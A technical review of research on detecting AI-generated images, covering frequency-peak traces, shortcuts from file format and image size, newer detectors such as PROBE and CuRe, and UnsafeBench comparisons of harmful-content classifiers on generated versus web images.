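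Five trained detectors had worked well enough on the original images to be tested further. Deleting the multiples of 1/16 reduced one detector's recall by an average of 51% in relative terms, and B-Free's by 26%. DE-FAKE's recall fell by 9%, another detector's fell by 6%, and RINE's did not fall. Even the worst affected detector lost no recall on images from Leonardo AI. Most of these detectors evidently relied on something other than the peaks. Mandelli and colleagues think that training on compressed images may be the reason. JPEG compression leaves its own periodic pattern, so a detector trained on such images may learn to ignore peaks altogether.

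The peaks are still usable evidence. Mandelli and colleagues built a simple detector that only averages the strength at multiples of 1/8, with a threshold set to flag 5% of photographs. It caught every image from Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Flux 1.1 Pro, but only 30% of those from Starry AI. Compression would probably defeat it, since Corvi and colleagues found that heavy JPEG compression completely hides the regular pattern in Stable Diffusion images.

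These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of why current detectors fail, which is that they rely on one generator's grid and that grid is missing from another's images. Detectors may still use other generator traces. Deleting a few frequencies leaves the rest of the spectrum intact, including any shortfall in fine detail, and some traces may not appear as peaks.

### A rule that covers only one generator

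Detectors often pass new generators' images as photographs. Different traces alone don't explain this, because a detector that had learned what photographs are like could reject an image with an unfamiliar trace. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that CNNSpot, the detector trained on ProGAN, had not learned what photographs are like.

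The detector correctly labelled between 98.6% and 99.6% of the photographs as real in every test. It detected 62.9% of images from CycleGAN and 59.1% from GauGAN, but only 3.1% from a latent diffusion model, 4.7% from a pixel-based diffusion model and 4.9% from DALL-E. Its overall accuracy on the last three was about 52% because it labelled almost every image as real.

Ojha and colleagues then plotted the detector's internal representations of four sets of images: ProGAN's images, the photographs used to train ProGAN, a latent diffusion model's images and the photographs used to train that model. ProGAN's images formed a compact cluster, and the other three sets were mixed together in a second one. Ojha and colleagues call the "real" category a sink class because it holds anything that is not a GAN image. They also compared average spectra and found that the repeated pattern in two GANs'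 images was missing from both diffusion images and photographs. They hypothesize that the detector learned to check for the GAN pattern and did not have to learn what photographs have in common.

To see how training could produce such a rule, suppose a detector measures only the strength of a GAN-style grid and the amount of fine detail, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Grid strength | Fine detail | Flagged if grid is above 0.5 | Flagged if detail is below 0.45 |
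|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three photographs | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three GAN images | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Three diffusion images | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

If the developer trains the detector on the photographs and the GAN images, a cut-off on grid strength classifies all six correctly. Any cut-off on fine detail gets at least one image wrong, because the softest photograph has less detail than the sharpest GAN image. Training will therefore favour the grid, and once the grid has eliminated the errors, the detector gains little from learning about detail.

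This detector passes all three diffusion images as real. Its accuracy on the photographs and diffusion images together is 50%, and all its errors are missed fakes. Changing the threshold on grid strength wouldn't help, because the photographs and diffusion images have the same grid values. But every diffusion image has less detail than every photograph, so a detector that measured detail could have separated them.

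If the developer trains on photographs and diffusion images instead, grid strength is useless, so the detector has to use detail. The resulting rule catches all the diffusion images and two of the three GAN images. Detectors therefore transfer much better from diffusion models to GANs than the reverse.

Ricker and colleagues found the same asymmetry in practice. They retrained the CNNSpot design twice, once on images from all five of their GANs and once on images from all five diffusion models, changing only the source of the generated images. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of photographs. The detector trained on GANs caught 26.34% of the diffusion images, while the one trained on diffusion models caught 94.26% of the GAN images. Ricker and colleagues conclude that Ojha and colleagues' explanation holds "in one direction". GAN traces are so easy to learn that a detector trained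 on them doesn't need to learn anything else, while a detector trained on diffusion images has to learn subtler differences from photographs, which GAN images also have.

Diffusion training does not always have this benefit. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a detector trained on a latent diffusion model did well on other diffusion models but failed to generalise properly to GANs. The grid in latent diffusion images could explain this by giving the detector another easy trace to rely on. The result also matches GenImage, where the detector trained on ADM, a pixel-based model, recognised most of BigGAN's images and the one trained on Stable Diffusion did not.

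Real detectors are also less extreme than the toy one. The best ready-made GAN detector that Ricker and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.914 on the five diffusion models, so it still usually gave diffusion images higher fake scores than real ones. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected only 25.7% of the diffusion images.

A detector can also learn only from photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues built one that uses an image-compression model to predict each pixel from its surroundings, and flags an image if its pixels are less predictable than the model estimated. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 on several generators, including DALL·E and Midjourney, although it had never trained on a generated image. Images from unfamiliar generators can therefore contain enough evidence to identify them as synthetic, but the one-sided rule doesn't use it.

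### File format and size as shortcuts

In some datasets, real and generated images differ in file format, which a detector can learn even more easily than a generator's trace. JPEG files save space by dividing an image into small blocks and discarding some of the fine detail in each, and a quality number sets how much is lost. PNG files discard nothing. GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, while its generated images are PNG. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues found similar mismatches in several other widely used datasets, and asked whether detectors trained on GenImage were partly detecting JPEG compression.

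In the first test, compressing the generated images sharply reduced the detectors' accuracy, even at quality 95. Precision stayed near 100%, so the detectors still recognized photographs but had started to miss generated images. The detector trained on BigGAN classified every compressed generated image as real. The detectors might have treated compression as a sign of a photograph, or compression might have destroyed the generators' traces.

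To separate these, Grommelt and colleagues used photographs, which have no generator traces for compression to destroy. They took uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ collection and ran them through the detector trained on Midjourney images, compressing them more heavily each time.

| Portrait format | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

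The detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the uncompressed portrait photographs as synthetic, and none of the most compressed ones. Only the compression had changed, so the detector must have been using compression as evidence that an image was real.

Detectors can also use image size as a shortcut. Each generator in GenImage makes square images of one size, from 128 pixels a side for BigGAN to 1,024 for Midjourney, whereas the photographs vary and are typically around 450 pixels a side. The detector resizes every image to 224 pixels a side before examining it. A typical photograph shrinks by about half, but a 256-pixel generated image hardly shrinks, and different amounts of resizing leave different marks on the image.

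Grommelt and colleagues tested for this on photographs of different sizes. They used detectors trained without the JPEG mismatch, because detectors trained with it would have classified almost every photograph as real. The detectors made most of their errors on photographs about as large as the generated images they had trained on. The BigGAN detector was accurate on most photographs but not on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because its 512-pixel training images were about as large as most of the photographs.

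Image size may also explain some of the successful transfers in GenImage. Grommelt and colleagues ordered the generators by image size and found that detectors tended to transfer better between generators with similar sizes. ADM and GLIDE both make 256-pixel images and both denoise pixels directly, so either similarity could explain the near-perfect transfer from ADM to GLIDE.

They then removed the mismatches one at a time. First they trained only on photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. Average accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.91% to 67.17%. At quality 60, where the compression probably erases much of the evidence, it rose by only 4.49 points.

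Equalising the format also slightly improved cross-generator accuracy on test images without further compression. This is puzzling because the same format mismatch runs through all of GenImage, so a detector that relied on it should have transferred well. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that, without the shortcut, a detector has to learn traces that are more widely shared. Another possibility they raise is that the original detectors learned to tell real JPEG marks from the imitations that diffusion models pick up from their training data, and those imitations may vary between generators.

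They also equalised image size by keeping only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. This left enough training data for only the three generators that make 512-pixel images: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. They then matched the number of photographs and generated images for each kind of object. The results improved even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

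| Detector | Average accuracy, original training data | Average accuracy, format and size matched | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.68% | 82.74% | 11.06 points |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% | 11.74 points |

One transfer got worse, with accuracy on Wukong after training on Stable Diffusion falling by about seven points. These generators make images of the same size, so the shortcut had apparently been inflating that result. GenImage's original scores therefore understated how well detectors transfer between most generators and overstated it between similar ones.

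### Shortcuts in current datasets and detectors

Researchers have known of these mismatches since at least 2024, but datasets still contain them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set of FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN faces in which all the photographs inspected share one JPEG setting and all the generated faces share another. A program could sort them perfectly from the file headers alone. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this set, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of that reflects generator traces. When their detectors' performance collapsed on a second dataset, the researchers could not tell whether the detectors had failed to transfer or had just lost a compression cue.

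A detector trained on mismatched data does not necessarily exploit the mismatch. The main experiments in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) also use JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. As a check, the researchers retrained their detector entirely on PNG files and tested it on PNG images and on JPEG versions at qualities 95 and 75. The retrained detector remained accurate on all three.

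Several other detectors do respond to compression itself. *BIAS-ID* (2026) tracks how a detector's raw score changes as the same image is compressed more heavily. With JPEG, the scores of AIDE and SPAI moved steadily toward "real". With WebP, another common format, DRCT's score moved toward "generated". B-Free, whose training was designed to avoid dataset biases, stayed stable under light and moderate JPEG compression. Accuracy alone would not have revealed all of these shifts, because a score can move a long way without crossing the threshold between "real" and "generated".

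The format mismatch cannot explain every failure. In Ojha and colleagues' data, the photographs and generated images had the same JPEG and PNG mismatch. A detector that treated uncompressed images as fake would have flagged the diffusion images, but CNNSpot classified more than 95% of them as real.

### Detectors that need no training

Detectors that involve no training cannot have learned a shortcut, so they provide a useful comparison. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested two such methods in June 2026 on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage, 100 from each of seven generators. The first method passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how much the image changes, on the assumption that generated images change less. Zhou and Wang measured this change with two image networks, AlexNet and VGG-16.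 The second method adds faint noise to an image and measures how much a pretrained vision model's representation of the image changes, on the assumption that the change is smaller for photographs.

Although these methods cannot learn a shortcut, a mismatched test set can still distort their scores. Zhou and Wang therefore ran each test twice, once on the original files and once after re-encoding every image as JPEG at quality 95. The table gives the AUC before and after further compression.

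| Method and test files | No further compression | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, AlexNet, original | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| Reconstruction, AlexNet, re-encoded | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| Reconstruction, VGG-16, original | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| Reconstruction, VGG-16, re-encoded | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |
| Noise, original | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.677 |
| Noise, re-encoded | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

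On the original files, compression seemed to improve the AlexNet version, raising its AUC by 0.022. The photographs were already JPEG-compressed and the generated images were not, so further compression at first changed the generated images more. Re-encoding halved the apparent gain to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from BigGAN's images. A researcher using the original files could have concluded that the method resists compression, when the result mostly reflected the files' compression history.

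Re-encoding hardly changed the differences between generators. With VGG-16, the seven generators kept the same order of difficulty for the reconstruction method, from GLIDE, the easiest, to VQDM, the hardest. The noise method's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.901 on BigGAN and from 0.408 to 0.400 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores are worse than chance because that model's images moved less than photographs did when noise was added. With fainter noise, the method worked slightly better than chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and with much stronger noise its AUC fell to 0.149.

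The methods never trained on the task, so neither a one-sided rule nor a shortcut learned in training can explain these differences. The images themselves must differ in ways that affect detection, and file format is not the main one. Image size may also contribute. When Zhou and Wang stopped resizing the images to a common size, the VGG-16 version's AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.528 on BigGAN but rose from 0.834 to 0.989 on Midjourney. The ranking of generators had held after the format correction, but it changed when the images were not resized. With only 100 images per generator, small differences between generators also mean little.

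### How much of the failure comes from the datasets?

The matched-data experiment gives the best estimate of how much format and size differences contribute to trained detectors' errors. Matching format and size reduced ResNet-50's average error from 28.3% to 17.3%, a drop of about 39%, and Swin-T's from 25.9% to 14.2%, a drop of about 45%. More than half of the error remained for both detectors.

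These averages include the generator that supplied the training images and its two close relatives, on which the detectors were already nearly perfect. The correction had a larger effect on the other five generators. ResNet-50's accuracy on those five must have averaged about 55% before the correction, barely above chance. Afterwards it averaged at least 72%, even assuming 100% accuracy on the three related generators. Dataset shortcuts can therefore keep a detector that would transfer moderately well to new generators from transferring much at all.

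This share may not apply elsewhere, because the experiment used two ordinary image classifiers and training images from three closely related latent diffusion models. The way images were cropped and resized also changed, which may have contributed to the gain, while the smaller training set probably reduced it. For the training-free methods, correcting the format changed overall AUC by only about 0.01, so the format mismatch caused almost none of their weakness.

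The remaining error may not all come from generator traces either. Grommelt and colleagues name two other differences that they did not remove. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, rather than on ImageNet, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. Some generators, including Stable Diffusion, also deliberately add a fingerprint to their images. A detector could learn this fingerprint but would not find it in images from other generators.

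Pairing photographs with their own reconstructions, as Rajan and colleagues did, removes the differences in subject and style too. But *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that the reconstructions all come from a single autoencoder, so the detector can still learn to rely on that autoencoder's traces. The paper adds a second set of reconstructions of the same photographs, made with SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens low-resolution images. The autoencoder's copies were closer to the originals by most measures but had unnatural edges in places, while SRGAN's had more natural edges and stronger block patterns. A detector trained on one set would therefore have learned from different evidence than a detector trained on the other, even with subject, size and format all matched.

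## Can a detector be built that works on unseen generators?

Designers of newer detectors have tried four main remedies. They start from a large pretrained model, match the photographs and generated images in the training data, measure how an image responds to processing, or search a generator for images that a detector gets wrong. Many detectors combine several of these.

### Features from a large pretrained model

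To avoid the one-sided rule, Ojha and colleagues kept the detector from learning its own image features. They passed each image through CLIP, left CLIP's weights unchanged, and trained only a simple classifier on the output. CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs for other purposes, so its features also describe what photographs look like. A small classifier on top of them cannot learn a new feature that responds only to one generator's grid.

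Park and colleagues trained this design and several others on GenImage's ADM images. It averaged 82.3% accuracy over the eight generators, compared with 74.8% for CNNSpot, but scored only 61.8% on Midjourney. One reason may be that it uses only CLIP's last layer, which mostly encodes what an image shows. When they trained a separate classifier on every third layer of CLIP's 24, the middle layers generally worked best. The best layer was the 12th for ADM and the 18th for BigGAN, and classifiers on different layers tended to misclassify different images. Their own detector, MoLD, therefore combines all the layers and weights them separately for each image. It averaged 88.2%, with 76.3% on Midjourney.

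More recent encoders seem to help further. In *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), a linear classifier on frozen features from Perception Encoder, MetaCLIP 2 or DINOv3 outperforms specialised detectors, especially on images collected online. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that these encoders saw generated images during pretraining. Perception Encoder learned from images with captions, some of which may have called an image AI-generated. DINOv3 was trained without captions but could still pick up low-level regularities. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) makes direct use of what Perception Encoder learned from captions. It starts its classifier from the encoder's representations of phrases such as "a real photo" and "AI generated", then refines it on labelled images.

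### Matched training data

The detectors B-Free and DDA train on photographs paired with generated images of the same content, so they can't use subject matter or format as shortcuts. DDA also aligns the pairs' pixels and frequencies. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested versions whose generated training images were Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructions of photographs from the COCO collection. Over seven benchmarks, B-Free averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy and DDA 88.1%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated ones, so chance is 50%. Six detectors trained on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images averaged only 61.0% to 70.9%.

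Matching may not explain the whole difference, because the detectors also used different encoders. A plain classifier on the DINOv2 encoder, trained on the same kind of reconstructions, averaged 87.4%, nearly as high as the two specialised designs.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) changes the training task instead. Its method, CuRe, blends a random photograph with a random generated image:

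blend = (1 − α) × photograph + α × generated image

The encoder has to estimate α, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so it must measure how much of the picture was generated as well as detect a trace. Blending also changes the subject matter, so a second stage compares these real-generated blends with blends of two photographs and blends of two generated images. Of the encoder's 1,024 feature directions, CuRe keeps the 128 that respond most strongly to the change from real to generated, relative to the other changes, and trains a linear classifier on them.

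The researchers trained CuRe only on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage, all as JPEGs. In repeated runs, it averaged 92.6% balanced accuracy across 20 subsets of the AIGIBench benchmark. The same encoder trained with ordinary "real" and "generated" labels averaged 80.2%.

### Measuring how an image responds to processing

A generated image already carries the statistical biases of one model, so a second model may alter it differently than it would alter a photograph. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (Uddin, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) presents GenRes++, a detector based on this idea. It passes each image through five networks that brighten it, remove noise, increase its resolution or restore faces. Perception Encoder then converts the original and the five altered copies into features, and a final network compares them.

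Uddin and colleagues trained GenRes++ on ProGAN images. It averaged 95.7% accuracy over 19 test sets, with a low of 76.3% on a pixel-based diffusion model. Without its altered copies of each image, the detector still averaged 91.4%, so the encoder and its fine-tuning account for most of the accuracy. The copies slow detection to about 4.6 seconds per image.

*CoDA* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller detector. It repeatedly adds random noise to an image, rounds the colours, averages the results and subtracts that average from the original. The rounding errors mostly cancel if the image's colours are spread evenly, but they leave a pattern if the colours cluster in narrow ranges, as Jia and colleagues found for generated images. A small network takes the result of the subtraction and the original image as input.

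After training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ProGAN, the detector CoDA averaged 91.0% accuracy on photorealistic images from 13 other generators. In another test, the training data included 320,000 images from those generators, but average accuracy was only 77.7% on test images covering 62 domains, from watercolours to CT scans. A detector can therefore transfer well between generators and still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

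### PROBE: searching a generator for the detector's mistakes

Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary training sets cover only a narrow part of what even one generator can produce. Their method, PROBE, modifies a generator so that it makes images that a detector, such as a ResNet-50, misses, then trains the detector on those images.

1. Train the detector in the usual way on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and photographs.
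2. Add a small set of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and freeze all its original weights. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.
3. Generate images from 20,000 COCO captions and run the detector on each. Also generate the image that the unmodified model makes from the same caption and the same starting noise.
4. Adjust the added weights to reduce the loss L = −log(1 − p) + λd. Here p is the detector's estimated probability that the image is generated, d measures how far the image differs from the unmodified model's version, and λ sets the importance of d.
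5. Save the images produced during this process and add an equal number of COCO photographs with corresponding captions. Fine-tune the detector on these and its original training data, in equal parts.

The first term of the loss is smaller when the generator misleads the detector. If p is 0.95, the term is −log(0.05), or about 3.0, and if p falls to 0.30, it is about 0.36. The generator could lower this term with meaningless noise, so the second term penalises images that differ too much from the generator's normal output. Cao and colleagues compute this difference, d, from the features of another image network, VGG-19, so d depends more on visible content than on individual pixels.

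Training the detector and a generator against each other should make the detector less reliant on any single trace. If it does rely on one, the generator can reduce its loss by suppressing that trace, and the detector then has to learn other evidence to recognise the new images.

PROBE raised ResNet-50's average over the seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%. On five of those benchmarks, about a third of the gain came from having more images. Adding ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images made from the same captions raised the five-benchmark average from 62.9% to 67.5%, while PROBE raised it to 76.0%. The search added about 5 GPU-hours to the 20 that ordinary generation would have taken.

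Cao and colleagues also applied PROBE to the DINOv2 detector, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 for both the reconstructions and the search. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, before and after PROBE for generators whose images were not used in training.

| Generator | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | DINOv2, before | DINOv2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney (GenImage) | 72.7 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 98.8 |
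| ADM | 51.0 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 91.0 |
| GLIDE (GenImage) | 53.6 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 92.1 |
| BigGAN | 50.0 | 49.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| DALL·E 3 | 54.5 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 99.4 |
| Adobe Firefly | 49.0 | 46.9 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Infinity (autoregressive) | 55.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 98.3 |
| FLUX | 55.0 | 76.8 | 49.3 | 66.8 |

PROBE greatly improved ResNet-50 on several generators but did not improve it at all on BigGAN or Firefly. Cao and colleagues found that BigGAN's images have a grid-like spectrum and form a separate cluster in the detector's features, far from the images PROBE produced. Searching one diffusion model evidently did not produce images with traces like a GAN's. DINOv2 did well on BigGAN but had trouble with FLUX, where ResNet-50 did better.

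### What the averages hide

PROBE with ResNet-50 averaged 79.1% on Synthbuster, a benchmark of nine generators. It scored between 90.2% and 94.9% on six of them, four of which were versions of Stable Diffusion, but only 57.4% on GLIDE, 48.3% on DALL·E 2 and 46.9% on Firefly. The detector was useless on at least two generators, but a user who read only the average would expect moderate reliability on all nine.

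Other detectors have weaknesses too. The results below come from Cao and colleagues, the CuRe researchers, Park and colleagues, Uddin and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and *EIB-Net* (Zhang, Ma and Cao, 2026), which presents a detector that examines only the smoothest patch of an image. Some figures are balanced accuracy and others plain accuracy, so the gap within each row is more informative than comparisons between rows.

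| Detector | Source of generated training images | Test sets | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE, DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 | 92.9% | 66.8% (FLUX) |
| DDA | Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructions | 20 | 85.0% | 48.8% (StyleGAN-XL) |
| CuRe | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 20 | 92.8% | 74.9% (IP-Adapter) |
| EIB-Net | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8 | 83.5% | 64.3% (VQDM) |
| MoLD | ADM | 8 | 88.2% | 76.3% (Midjourney) |
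| GenRes++ | ProGAN | 19 | 95.7% | 76.3% (pixel-based diffusion) |
| CoDA | ProGAN | 8 | 97.5% | 92.8% (ADM) |

The choice of test sets can inflate a detector's average score. EIB-Net's 83.5% average includes Stable Diffusion 1.4, which supplied its training images, and the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. It scored almost 100% on those three but averaged 73.7% on the other five generators. GenRes++'s 19 test sets include ProGAN itself. They also include three settings each of GLIDE and a latent diffusion model, so each of these two generators counts three times in the average.

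Low accuracy can also have different causes. DDA was near chance on both StyleGAN-XL (48.8%) and Which Face Is Real, a set of StyleGAN faces (51.6%). Its AUC on StyleGAN-XL was 0.433, so it did not reliably rank the generated images above real ones. On the faces its AUC was 0.875, so the problem was mainly the threshold. CuRe had a similar threshold problem on CycleGAN, with 70.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.986. A researcher who knows which generator made each image can adjust the threshold for each generator, but a platform receives images from all of them together and generally has to use one threshold.

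### Has the gap closed?

Better encoders and broader training data may have closed most of the gap. The strongest support comes from an experiment in the CuRe paper that varied both the encoder and the training task. With CuRe's blending task, AUC on AIGIBench was 0.801 with CLIP, 0.835 with DINOv2, 0.890 with DINOv3 and 0.975 with Perception Encoder. Perception Encoder reached 0.893 with ordinary labels, so switching to it from CLIP helped more than switching to the new task. All the generated training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but AIGIBench includes images from GANs, commercial generators and tools that place a given person in new scenes.

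Broader training data also helps. *REALIS* cites an earlier study, Community Forensics, which collected images from 4,803 generators and found that detectors transferred better as the number and diversity of training generators grew. On the hardest processed images in REALIS, the best ready-made detector had an AUC of 0.550, and the best one trained on REALIS had 0.752, which is much better but still far from reliable.

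One objection is that each new family of generators reopens the gap, and researchers close it only afterwards. The best evidence for this comes from Chrysidis and colleagues, who tested detectors on images from X. Between 2023 and 2025, the detectors' recall fell consistently while their false-alarm rate stayed fairly stable, so they missed more of the newer generated images. One of the detectors, RINE, uses CLIP's intermediate layers, so pretrained features did not prevent the decline.

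Detectors can also fail when a generator is trained further without a change in architecture. Cao and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further to produce more photographic images, using the same prompts, random seeds and settings. Most detectors did well on the original and much worse on the modified version. PROBE did well on both.

The low scores on the commercial generators in REALIS are also weaker evidence for the sceptic than they seem. REALIS includes those generators only in its "Expert" set, whose images were selected for difficulty. Restricting the set to the hardest generators lowered the mean AUC of ready-made detectors from 0.809 to 0.723. The low scores could therefore partly reflect how the images were selected, rather than the generators being new or commercial.

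The main weakness of the optimistic case is its use of "unseen". If *Simplicity Prevails* is right about why recent encoders work, a generator missing from the detector's training set can still have had its images in the encoder's pretraining data. Testing on that generator would then partly measure what the encoder had already learned about it, and the encoder's advantage could fade as newer generators appear.

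This objection applies even to the strong results in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. Its detector, FOX, adapts DINOv3 with LoRA. The training data come from XPlainVerse, whose generated images are edited versions of real ones, and the researchers chose when to stop training by testing on a separately collected set. FOX's mean AUC was 0.974 over 14 generators absent from its training data. But DINOv3 dates from 2025, so its own training data could include images from any of those generators that came out earlier. FOX is newer than all 14, so its designers could also have chosen its design with such generators in mind.

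On present evidence, a detector can work on most existing generators, including ones it wasn't trained on, but nobody can guarantee that it will work on the next one. Pretrained features have raised average scores too much, and across too many generator families, for the gains to be just overfitting to one benchmark. But the failures on FLUX and StyleGAN-XL were hard to predict from the training data, and a platform would discover such a failure only by testing.

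### Tests that could settle the dispute

A fair test must account for the order in which generators appeared. *AI-GenBench* (2025) arranges 36 generators by release date, from 2017 to 2024, so that researchers can train detectors on older ones and test them on newer ones. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses this benchmark because the usual cross-generator test ignores release order. However, an encoder pretrained on web images from 2025 could have been exposed to images from all 36 generators, even if its classifier was trained only on images from generators released by 2020.

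A stricter test would freeze the encoder, classifier and threshold, then apply them unchanged to generators released later. Thakur and colleagues ran a short version of this test, with only one new generator. A longer version would run the detector on each major release as it appeared, using generated images matched to photographs in subject and format, and report recall, false alarms and AUC separately for each generator. If recall stayed high through several releases, even on the generator that was hardest to detect, the optimist would be right. Repeated drops that disappeared only after retraining would support the sceptic, even if retraining worked as well as it did for Leng and colleagues.

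Another experiment could show why the recent encoders work. Researchers could pretrain the same encoder twice, once on web images from before generated pictures became common and once on the same number of recent ones, then train identical classifiers on the features from each version. If the older data worked equally well, the features would reflect something general about photographs. If only the recent data worked, developers would probably have to keep replacing the encoder as generators change.

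## Do harmful-content classifiers do worse on generated images than on photographs?

Some classifiers do worse on generated images, mainly on sexual and violent content. The best evidence is *UnsafeBench*, in which Qu and colleagues ran eight classifiers on images from the web and on generated ones. Other classifiers in the benchmark did about equally well on both or better on the generated images. Some of the differences come from the mix of images rather than their origin.

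### The UnsafeBench comparison

Qu and colleagues based their benchmark on the 11 categories of an OpenAI content policy, which range from violence and sexual content to political material and spam. They turned the policy's definitions into search terms, added examples from a language model, and used the resulting 158 terms to search LAION-5B and Lexica. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages, and Lexica is a gallery of images that people have generated, mostly with Stable Diffusion. The LAION-5B images in the benchmark are probably not all photographs, since the examples included "political cartoons" and "disturbing art or illustrations".

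The searches returned 12,932 images. Two of the researchers independently labelled each one as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third voted when they disagreed. Discarding the unusable images, such as blurry ones, left 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones.

Qu and colleagues tested the five conventional classifiers described earlier and the vision-language models GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each vision-language model judged every image three times, with differently worded prompts, and the researchers used the majority answer. They counted a refusal as "unsafe". They scored each classifier only on the categories it is meant to cover, so the Stable Diffusion filter and NudeNet have scores only for sexual content, while Q16 has scores for nine categories.

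Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Classifier | Training images | Web images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Not listed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
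| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

The most informative comparison is between NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded, which both put a small trained classifier on top of CLIP and differ mainly in their training images. NSFW_Detector was trained on web images, and its score fell by 0.105 on generated ones. MultiHeaded was trained on generated images, and its score rose by 0.123. Both scores should have fallen if the generated images were simply harder to judge.

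The gap between the two classifiers may be partly due to how closely each one's training data matches the test. NSFW_Detector's training images came from LAION-400M, another collection by the organisation behind LAION-5B, so the web half of the test may resemble them unusually closely. MultiHeaded comes from earlier work by several of the researchers behind the test, so its training labels may follow the same view of what counts as unsafe.

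Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored almost the same on web images (0.712) as on generated ones (0.707). LLaVA scored higher on generated images than on web images (0.634 versus 0.426), as did InstructBLIP (0.589 versus 0.520). MultiHeaded did better on generated images in four of its five categories, all except hate.

The classifier Q16 did no worse on average on generated images than on web images, even though its labelled training images were all real. Its F1 averaged 0.53 across nine categories on both. From web to generated images, F1 fell in five categories, including violence (0.693 to 0.612), and rose in four, including shocking content (0.630 to 0.836).

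Most of the classifiers were also easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image when that image was generated.

### How the share of unsafe images changes F1

The two halves of UnsafeBench contain different proportions of unsafe images, and a formula shows how much that alone can change F1. Let π be the share of images that are unsafe, r the classifier's recall and f the share of safe images that it wrongly flags. Out of all the images, it then correctly flags πr, misses π(1 − r) and wrongly flags (1 − π)f. F1 is twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error:

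F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

A hypothetical classifier catches 85% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, whatever their source. Its F1 differs between the two halves only because their shares of unsafe images differ. The table compares its scores with the actual scores of GPT-4V and Q16 in six categories. In cells with two figures, the first is for web images.

| Category | Unsafe share | Invented classifier | GPT-4V | Q16 |
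|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 26.7%, 71.7% | 0.75, 0.89 | 0.724, 0.875 | 0.630, 0.836 |
| Political | 41.4%, 75.6% | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.605, 0.909 | 0.271, 0.597 |
| Deception | 50.0%, 17.8% | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.827, 0.422 | 0.762, 0.384 |
| Hate | 21.5%, 9.8% | 0.71, 0.53 | 0.556, 0.254 | 0.641, 0.336 |
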